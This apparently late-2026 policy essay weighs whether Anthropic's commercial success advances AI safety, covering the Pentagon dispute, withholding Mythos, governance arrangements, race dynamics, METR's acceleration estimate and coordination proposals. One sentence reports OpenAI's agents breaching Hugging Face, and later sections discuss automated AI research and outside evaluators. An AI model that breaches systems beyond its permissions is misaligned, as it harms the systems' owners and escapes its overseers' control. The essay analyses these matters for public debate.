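Anthropic published its weaker scaling policy in the same week of February 2026 that it refused the US government's terms for military use of Claude. The Pentagon wanted unrestricted use, but Anthropic wanted assurances that the military wouldn't use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. Dario Amodei said Anthropic refused because current models weren't reliable enough to run weapons without people and because mass surveillance at home was incompatible with democracy.

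Anthropic lost a contract worth up to $200 million, about one day's revenue at its third-quarter rate. The Pentagon also designated the company a supply-chain risk, which can make other government contractors wary of using Claude. OpenAI reached a deal with the Pentagon within days and said it contained similar limits.

The courts have disagreed about the government's response. In August a federal court in California ruled that a parallel designation under another law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one, and Anthropic asked the full court to reconsider, as The Next Web reported in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (October 2026). In *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026), the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explained that the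 majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. If other customers come to agree, a developer's control over its models will put it at a commercial disadvantage.

A pure profit-maximiser would probably have settled. The lost contract was small, but the designation threatened sales to companies across the American economy, and Anthropic kept to its terms through months of litigation. It may have expected to gain recruits and sympathetic customers, but it couldn't have known that these gains would outweigh the loss. This is good evidence that a frontier lab can keep a costly limit on the use of its models, but it isn't evidence about alignment spending, since none of the disputed terms concerned research.

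The limits were also narrow. The Future of Life Institute says that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all abandoned earlier bans on military applications between 2024 and 2026 and began to seek defence work. An interviewer asked Amodei about Anthropic's possible role in an American strike that reportedly killed around 120 children. He said he didn't know how the military had used Claude, but that such a use "doesn't even violate our red lines", because a person had made the final decision.

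### Holding back Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to offer Claude Mythos Preview to the public. Mythos could find and exploit unknown software flaws without human help. It had found thousands of them, in virtually every major operating system and web browser, and some runs cost less than $50. Anthropic gave access only to vetted organisations, through Project Glasswing, saying that defenders needed time to repair their software before attackers had similar tools.

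Anthropic had published no promise that required this restraint, which came two months after it gave up its promise to pause. Its scaling policy's thresholds cover chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems and automated research. Williams and Freund had noticed that the February revision dropped references to cyber operations.

Anthropic held back Mythos, its best product, while rivals were close behind, contrary to what critics would expect. But it did so in a quarter when its revenue grew by 144%, so it could do without the extra sales, and it was still selling Mythos to organisations it had chosen. A wide release might also have caused attacks that damaged the company. In June, Anthropic offered everyone Fable 5, a successor with more safeguards, so the general public waited about two months.

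Anthropic backed away from its thirty-day data rule in September, after growth had slowed. Two decisions about different safeguards can't establish a pattern, but they fit the idea that a lab can show more restraint when it is ahead of its competitors.

When Anthropic withheld Mythos, it limited deployment but kept developing more powerful models, and the decision didn't commit it to any alignment research. The decision does show that a lab can delay a valuable release when no rule requires it to, but also that no rule would have stopped Anthropic from releasing the model.

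### Who can hold Anthropic to its purpose?

Three arrangements are supposed to keep Anthropic to its public purpose now that anyone can buy its shares.

Public benefit company law mainly allows directors to fund safety work, rather than requiring it. If they spend $500 million on alignment research that brings in no revenue, they can defend this as part of their duty to balance shareholders' returns against the public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. But courts will generally accept any balance that informed directors without a personal stake could sensibly have chosen, including one with much less alignment research. Only shareholders can sue to enforce the duty, so a member of the public harmed by an AI accident could not. In a listed company in Delaware, where Anthropic is incorporated, shareholders need 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less, to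 sue. At the flotation price of $83, that is at most about 24,000 shares. The flotation therefore made it easier for a shareholder who cares about safety to bring a case, but not much easier to win it.

The Long-Term Benefit Trust has more direct power. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes five trustees whose special shares carry no right to profits but let them elect directors. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) says the trustees could at first elect one of five directors, and would gain a second and a third as time passed or the company raised more money. They also get advance notice of certain major decisions. According to the prospectus, they can now generally elect and remove a majority of the board. Since April 2026 they have been able to demand an outside review of a Risk Report, and Anthropic needs their approval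 of the reviewers.

The trustees can't vote on most other shareholder business and have no direct veto over a model's release or a change to the scaling policy. The board approves policy changes after consulting them. To stop a cut in alignment research, the trustees would have to persuade or replace the directors.

The way the trustees have used their power so far gives little sign that they would. Their appointments in 2026 included Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis, which fits Mowshowitz's description of the trust as a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Mowshowitz also concluded from the prospectus that the founders and employees, voting together, can overrule the trust.

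A company owned by the seven co-founders holds a single share with 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the directors whom the trustees don't choose. Issuing new shares doesn't reduce that percentage, so outside shareholders can't outvote the founders on these matters, and a hostile bidder can't take control by buying up the stock. This seriously weakens the argument that investors will force Anthropic to maximise profit.

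Investors can still sell their shares. Nolan reported that Anthropic's market value had slipped from about $1.76 trillion after its first day of trading towards $1 trillion by 28 November. At a lower share price, Anthropic raises less money from its next share sale, and researchers who hold stock earn less. Half of the company's compute commitments come due by the end of 2030, so its founders can ignore a shareholder's letter more easily than a falling share price.

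The founders' votes also wouldn't protect alignment research if the founders themselves decided that the race left no money for it. Outside shareholders couldn't outvote them. The trustees might try to replace the board, but they would need employees not to side with the founders. OpenAI's directors had clear legal authority when they dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, its main supplier of compute, and Altman was back within five days.

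Anthropic's trustees would also have to find out about a cut to the alignment budget before they could act on it. The company has promised to brief them regularly on model training, tests, safeguards and risk analysis, but not on that budget.

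## Does a safety-minded lab at the frontier make its rivals safer, or only faster?

Even if Anthropic protects its alignment budget for decades, that money will make rivals' models safer only if they adopt something it paid for. Rivals have done this several times since 2022, mostly when it also improved their products or when a government asked for it. Over the same period, the safety-minded labs also gave rivals better models to imitate and a much bigger market to pursue.

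*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) gives Anthropic's current account of how its work is supposed to spread. Amodei writes that the race to the top means showing that responsible practices are possible and using market-like pressure to spread them, not building safe AI faster than others can build unsafe AI. Other companies can adopt published methods, or match practices that attract good recruits. Detailed public analyses of risk can also help society oversee the whole industry.

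### Methods that Meta and DeepSeek copied

RLHF has spread furthest. When Baidu unveiled ERNIE Bot in March 2023, less than four months after ChatGPT's launch, it listed human feedback among the chatbot's techniques. Later that year, Meta described its own version in *Llama 2* (Touvron and colleagues, 2023). Meta collected more than a million human comparisons and trained two scoring models, one for helpfulness and one for safety. It trained the safety model partly on comparisons that Anthropic had published, so Anthropic's research went directly into a rival's product.

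The Chinese developer DeepSeek has also used Constitutional AI, which Anthropic developed to make models harmless with less human labelling. DeepSeek used the method for questions without checkable answers, with the model's own votes as feedback, according to its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). But DeepSeek valued the method for improving the answers, and credited it with much better results in subjective evaluations.

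Both methods recovered their costs. There is much less public evidence that Meta or any Chinese developer has taken up the expensive work, such as searching a model for hidden objectives. Meta and all three Chinese developers in the Future of Life Institute's index failed on existential safety.

RLHF is also evidence for the critics, because it helped Baidu and Meta compete as well as making their chatbots better behaved.

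### Frameworks, with a deadline

Anthropic published the first safety framework in 2023. OpenAI followed that December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. That same month, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Meta, one of the sixteen, published its framework a week before the Paris summit. It promised not to release a system that it judged high-risk, and to stop developing one whose risk it judged critical and couldn't reduce. Meta was then giving away the weights of its best models, so this was a real change, at least in its stated policy.

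Governments probably deserve as much credit for this as Anthropic does, since Meta acted when it had an official deadline. But without Anthropic's example, governments would have had less to ask for.

The evidence from China is thinner. Z.ai, then called Zhipu AI, made the same promise in Seoul, but none of the twelve companies METR counted with published frameworks in 2025 was Chinese. Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, published a framework that July with the consultancy Concordia AI. This shows that the idea had reached China, but the institute's framework doesn't bind Alibaba or DeepSeek.

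Meta and the three leading labs have since weakened their promises to pause, so imitation may work in both directions.

### Staff who take their worries with them

Amodei thinks recruitment is an underrated way to spread safety practices. When candidates join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that, almost without fail, those companies become much more interested in the practice after a few candidates do. This is plausible because labs compete fiercely for a small number of researchers. But Amodei has an obvious interest in believing it, and he doesn't name a practice or a company that changed.

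Staff also move between labs. Shengjia Zhao, who helped create ChatGPT at OpenAI, is now Meta's chief AI scientist. He and Summer Yue, Meta's director of alignment and risk, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the July statement on slowing AI down. Zhao added that AI that could outperform the best people at almost everything would bring "unprecedented social and safety risks".

Meta has therefore hired senior people who worry about advanced AI and made one of them responsible for alignment. But within weeks of the statement, Zuckerberg published his essay opposing even a month's delay, so these hires haven't gained control of the company's policy. Researchers also bring knowledge of how their old employer builds its models, which can speed up their new employer's work.

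### When a promise becomes a legal duty

A law can make every large developer adopt a practice that one of them began voluntarily. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Previously, Meta could have withdrawn its framework at any time. The law is the firmest evidence that a practice begun at Anthropic now binds Meta. Anthropic endorsed the bill before it passed, but in 2024 it had asked legislators to soften a stricter Californian bill, SB 1047, which the governor later vetoed.

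New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and covers developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They will have to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). Illinois will go further by requiring annual independent audits from 2028, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explained in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026).

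These laws mostly let companies decide what their frameworks contain, so a company can satisfy the law with an undemanding one. In New York, the maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, which Meta takes in as revenue about every two minutes. The laws would also be hard to enforce against a developer in Hangzhou, and they can't stop Americans from downloading weights already published.

Outside scrutiny may be spreading faster. In September 2026, Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. Later that month, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, recommended similar steps for the industry. On 3 December the White House said that Meta and five other companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, Reuters reported in *Trump's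 AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026). Visiting auditors have less access than embedded evaluators, and Meta hadn't yet had to show that it had hired an auditor. Still, outside scrutiny became something like an industry norm less than three months after Anthropic volunteered for it.

### What the labs keep to themselves

Outsiders can learn only from what the labs publish. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that Anthropic kept some evidence out of METR's assessment, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

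A lab's public reports can also leave the wrong impression. Anthropic's public risk report in August said that AI was speeding up the company's research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less certain, giving a central estimate just below two and describing a higher figure as plausible. Using figures from the private report, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

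The difference between 1.97 and 2 is trivial, but most readers would take "not yet by a factor of 2" to mean a figure well below 2. That matters because Amodei's third way of spreading safety depends on such reports informing the public.

### Saving a lead for later

Critics accept that some safety work spreads, but they think that the speed-up costs more than the spread is worth. The usual defence is that a careful lab should get ahead now and slow down later. Alexander (2023), in *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, reconstructed it as follows:

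1. Alignment researchers learn more from a powerful model than from a weak one, so a year of research just before AI becomes dangerous is worth more than a year now.
2. The careful developers are ahead, say by two years. If they slow down for two years, the careless ones catch up and start to set the pace.
3. The careful developers can therefore slow down only once, and should save the two years for the end.

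Alexander described two related arguments. If researchers find all the easy improvements now, later progress will depend on buying more computers, which is slow and hard to hide. And if AI develops earlier, the first alarming accident may come years before the really dangerous systems, leaving the world time to react.

The drawback is that even harmless chatbots make dangerous systems arrive sooner. Alexander noted that forecasters on the website Metaculus had moved their expected date for superintelligence from 2043 to 2031, though he thought they had overreacted. In his example, alignment researchers would have eight years instead of twenty.

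Suppose the safety-minded labs caused the whole twelve-year change, and later used a two-year lead to work on alignment. They would have lost twelve early years and gained two late ones, so a late year would have to be worth at least six early ones. If the plan had only a 50% chance of working, a late year would have to be worth at least twelve. But if those labs moved the date forward by only one year and the rest would have happened anyway, then with the same 50% chance, a late year would need to be worth only as much as an early one.

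The first of Alexander's three objections was that leads hadn't lasted. DeepMind thought it was building a lead, but OpenAI caught up. OpenAI then thought the same, but within months Google, Meta and Anthropic had comparable language models. After OpenAI released its image generator DALL-E, small start-ups matched it just as quickly. Since then, distillation has made catching up even cheaper.

Second, the alignment researchers he had spoken to already had plenty of work to do with existing models. One thought the case for acceleration had made sense five years earlier, when there was almost nothing worth experimenting on, but no longer did.

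Third, the plan depends on the companies that raced later using their lead for safety, when using it for products would be most profitable, and on the government responding sensibly. OpenAI and Anthropic are still competing, although OpenAI's charter did promise to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that was close to building AGI and to help it instead. A typical trigger was a better-than-even chance of success within two years. Alexander asked who would decide which projects counted as safety-conscious and whether their odds were that good.

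Some events since 2023 have favoured the original argument. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published in September, Amodei wrote that slowing down in 2023 would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria, because the models could hardly deceive anyone or act by themselves. He calls today's models an almost endless gold mine of insight. When OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face, it was also the kind of early alarm Alexander had described. The breach did little damage and helped persuade Amodei that the industry should slow down.

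Amodei's account implies that now is the time to use the lead. He thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. But Anthropic doesn't have a two-year lead, because OpenAI is right behind it.

### The case for slowing down

Katja Grace, who surveys AI researchers about the future of their field, thought that people worried about AI had dismissed the simpler option of persuading others not to build a dangerous superintelligence. In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), she noted that they considered this hopeless, yet would attempt something as ambitious as designing a safe superintelligence.

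She argued that economic pressure is weaker than it looks. People have held back valuable technologies for safety or ethical reasons, including nuclear power, human cloning and many kinds of medical research. American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection killed about 500,000 people a year. Countries have often adopted similar restrictions without a treaty. AI may be harder to restrain than cloning, because it earns money at every step and companies already depend on it.

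Grace also questioned whether AI development is really an arms race. In her simplest game, two players each decide whether to build. Building costs 1, and a player who builds alone takes 10 from the other. Each player then does best to build whatever the other does. She changed the game by adding a 50% chance that any building at all destroys everything, which costs each player 10. The average payoffs to the first player become:

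| | Rival builds | Rival doesn't build |
|---|---|---|
| First player builds | −6 | −1 |
| First player doesn't build | −10 | 0 |

Now each player does best to copy the other, so neither has a reason to build if it trusts the other not to.

The result depends on the odds of disaster. With Grace's payoffs, building alone is worthwhile if the chance of disaster is below 45%. The typical machine-learning researcher in her survey put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 5% to 10%, which would make this an ordinary arms race. But human extinction is surely worse than losing a contest. If extinction counts as a loss of 100 for each player instead of 10, building alone stops being worthwhile at about 8%, which is within the researchers' range. Grace said the payoffs were made up, and her point was that nobody should assume racing is rational.

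Her more detailed model bears on whether a safety-minded lab should stay at the frontier. Each side divides its effort between safety and capability, and some of one side's safety work also makes the other side's AI safer. In one case, unaligned AI has a 7% chance of causing doom, the rival puts no effort into safety, and the careful side would have no chance of finishing first if it worked only on safety. Working only on safety is still the careful side's best choice, provided that half the benefit of its work reaches the rival.

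If risk falls in proportion to safety, that choice cuts the chance of doom from 7% to 3.5%. If the rival benefits from only a tenth of the work, the chance falls only to 6.3%, and trying to win looks more sensible. How readily rivals adopt safety work therefore matters as much in Grace's model as in Amodei's theory, but she reaches a different recommendation because, in her model, a careful lab has less need to win when rivals adopt more of that work.

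Amodei could reply that Grace's model takes each side's resources as given. A lab that did only safety work would soon have no customers and much less money for that work, unless donors or governments paid.

### Would others have done it anyway?

Defenders of the safety-minded labs reply to Grace and Alexander that without Anthropic, its customers would have bought from OpenAI or Google, and its engineers would have worked there. They argue that if people who worry about AI refuse to build it, people who worry less will build it almost as fast. Grace reported an earlier version of this objection, in which criticism discourages the friendliest companies most and "the reckless ones will get there first".

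Anthropic's early history supports the reply. The company held back the first Claude in 2022, and the race began that November anyway. Investors were also eager to fund AI companies, so another group could probably have raised the same money.

But OpenAI, which launched ChatGPT, had also started out to make AI safe. Its founders set it up partly because they didn't trust Google with the technology, and Anthropic's founders set up their lab partly because they didn't trust OpenAI. Alexander thought founding OpenAI destroyed the hope of avoiding a race by letting DeepMind go slowly. Each lab could say that others would have advanced without it, and each might have been right, but that doesn't excuse them collectively, because the others were largely these same labs.

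Nobody can measure how much OpenAI and Anthropic sped up AI. Google already had the main technical ideas and plenty of money, so language models would surely have improved without the two labs. But Google might have waited longer to release its chatbots, which it was still holding back in 2022. OpenAI and Anthropic plausibly brought commercial AI forward by a year or more, though a year is a guess.

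### Twice as fast

The best evidence on Anthropic's own speed comes from METR, which concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny reported that the assessment took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff eleven weeks and included interviews with around fifteen employees.

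The estimate uses Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. Scores rose 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from every developer gave 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than others do. METR wouldn't have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3.

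Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reported the result as Anthropic developing its AI around twice as fast as a year earlier. This slightly overstates the result, because scores on tasks with clear answers may not reflect ability in messier work. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) noted this limit but still considered the result significant, partly because METR had found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

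METR was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused the change. This weakens the argument that early research would use up the easy improvements and later progress would depend on buying chips. Plenty of improvements seem to have been left for AI systems to help find.

The doubling also makes a lead harder to use. Suppose a rival is one year behind at the old pace. If both companies start improving twice as fast, the rival reaches the leader's present level in six months, so the leader has half as long to work on safety before losing its place. The alignment team might also work twice as fast by using the same AI tools, but legislators and courts won't.

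In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed little catastrophic risk. METR also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. Neither judgment measures how much Anthropic speeds up its rivals, who also use AI in their research.

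Anthropic's plan to have AI build better AI gives it a reason not to slow down unless its rivals do too. As Mowshowitz reads the prospectus, the company expects to lose to its rivals if the plan fails. Six weeks earlier, Amodei wrote that this kind of self-improvement must proceed "very carefully, if at all". The two positions are compatible if rules slow everyone down. Without such rules, the profits meant to pay for safety depend on the process Amodei fears most.

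A lab can also overvalue its own place at the frontier. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists a section in Anthropic's August report on the benefits of the company operating as a frontier AI developer. Those benefits may be real, but if Anthropic weighs them against the risks of its models, it has to judge how much good it does, and few companies judge themselves harshly on that.

### Nobody wants to slow down alone

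*Pacing the Frontier* appeared on 28 July with signatures from staff at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, according to *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026). The number of signatures later reached 1,171. The employees wrote that the world might need time to deal with emerging risks, but that every company and country was under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop technical and governance tools for slowing all frontier developers together.

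The signatories included Amodei, Jan Leike and the chief scientists of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, so some of the people making the request help lead the competing labs. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, commented that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI now at the start-up Thinking Machines, wanted labs to start designing the tools voluntarily, before the government got involved. None of the first twenty signatories listed on the statement's website works for a Chinese company.

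Amodei's September essay proposed three steps:

- Every frontier company gives embedded evaluators continuing access to its work. Banks already have supervisors who work on site in a similar way.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to how fast AI advances. They would need the government's help, partly because competition law restricts agreements between rivals.
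- Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, China above all.

Anthropic committed itself only to the first step, which lets outsiders see how fast the company is going but doesn't slow it down.

In November, Amodei outlined a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, and would limit how fast AI can improve itself. For example, developers would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He still opposes a general pause as neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. He also admits that the race to the top works better for the leading company, "but being ahead also accelerates the field".

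### Is this regulatory capture?

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). He meant that a company was shaping rules to protect itself from competitors.

The worry has some basis. A $25 million testing bill is trivial for the largest labs but would add 10% to a $250 million training budget. Exempting small developers can solve that problem, as New York's revenue threshold does. But a speed limit that made every lab wait 75 days between model generations would let the leader keep its lead, whereas Anthropic would probably lose first place if it waited alone. Amodei presents coordination as a way to gain time "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

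But a sincere lab would want the same rule, so the fact that it helps Anthropic doesn't show why Amodei proposed it. Support for a ceiling on how capable any model may be would be better evidence of motive than support for a speed limit, because rivals could catch up while the leader waited at the ceiling. If Anthropic supported a ceiling that would end its lead, the charge of regulatory capture would be much weaker.

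Unlike Sacks, who fears that the plan would give the government too much power on Anthropic's behalf, Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, fears that it would leave too much power with Anthropic. Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom, and he wants regulation. But he doesn't think the industry should police itself, least of all when the company proposing the rules is winning the race and preparing to sell shares.

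METR's autumn assessment gives Karpf some support, and the redactions are only one reason. Bot Mutiny reported that Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety midway through the assessment, so the 6% safety share it published in the summer has still not been independently checked. METR took no payment, but it acknowledged that criticising the redactions could affect its future access. One member of its team had also turned down a job offer from Anthropic. Evaluators who answered to a regulator would depend less on the goodwill of the company they were assessing.

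### What the labs now concede

The original claim was that a rich, careful lab could afford safety and still keep up with Meta and Baidu. Anthropic has come close to doing both. But its chief executive now believes that safety also requires time, and the company's revenue can't provide that time unless rivals slow down too. Outcompeting those rivals would not restrain them. His plan would require a law to restrain Meta and an international agreement to restrain Baidu and Alibaba.

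Commercial success still matters in this version, because a lab at the frontier can show legislators evidence that outsiders don't have, and governments listen to companies worth more than a trillion dollars. But that success also gives Anthropic more to lose from strict rules, and gives its opponents a reason to distrust its advice.

The concession also makes Grace's essay look better than it did in 2022. Amodei may be right that alignment researchers could learn little from weak models in 2023. But diplomats and legislators didn't need powerful models to start working out how companies and countries could check on one another, and if they had started then, they would now have three more years of practice.
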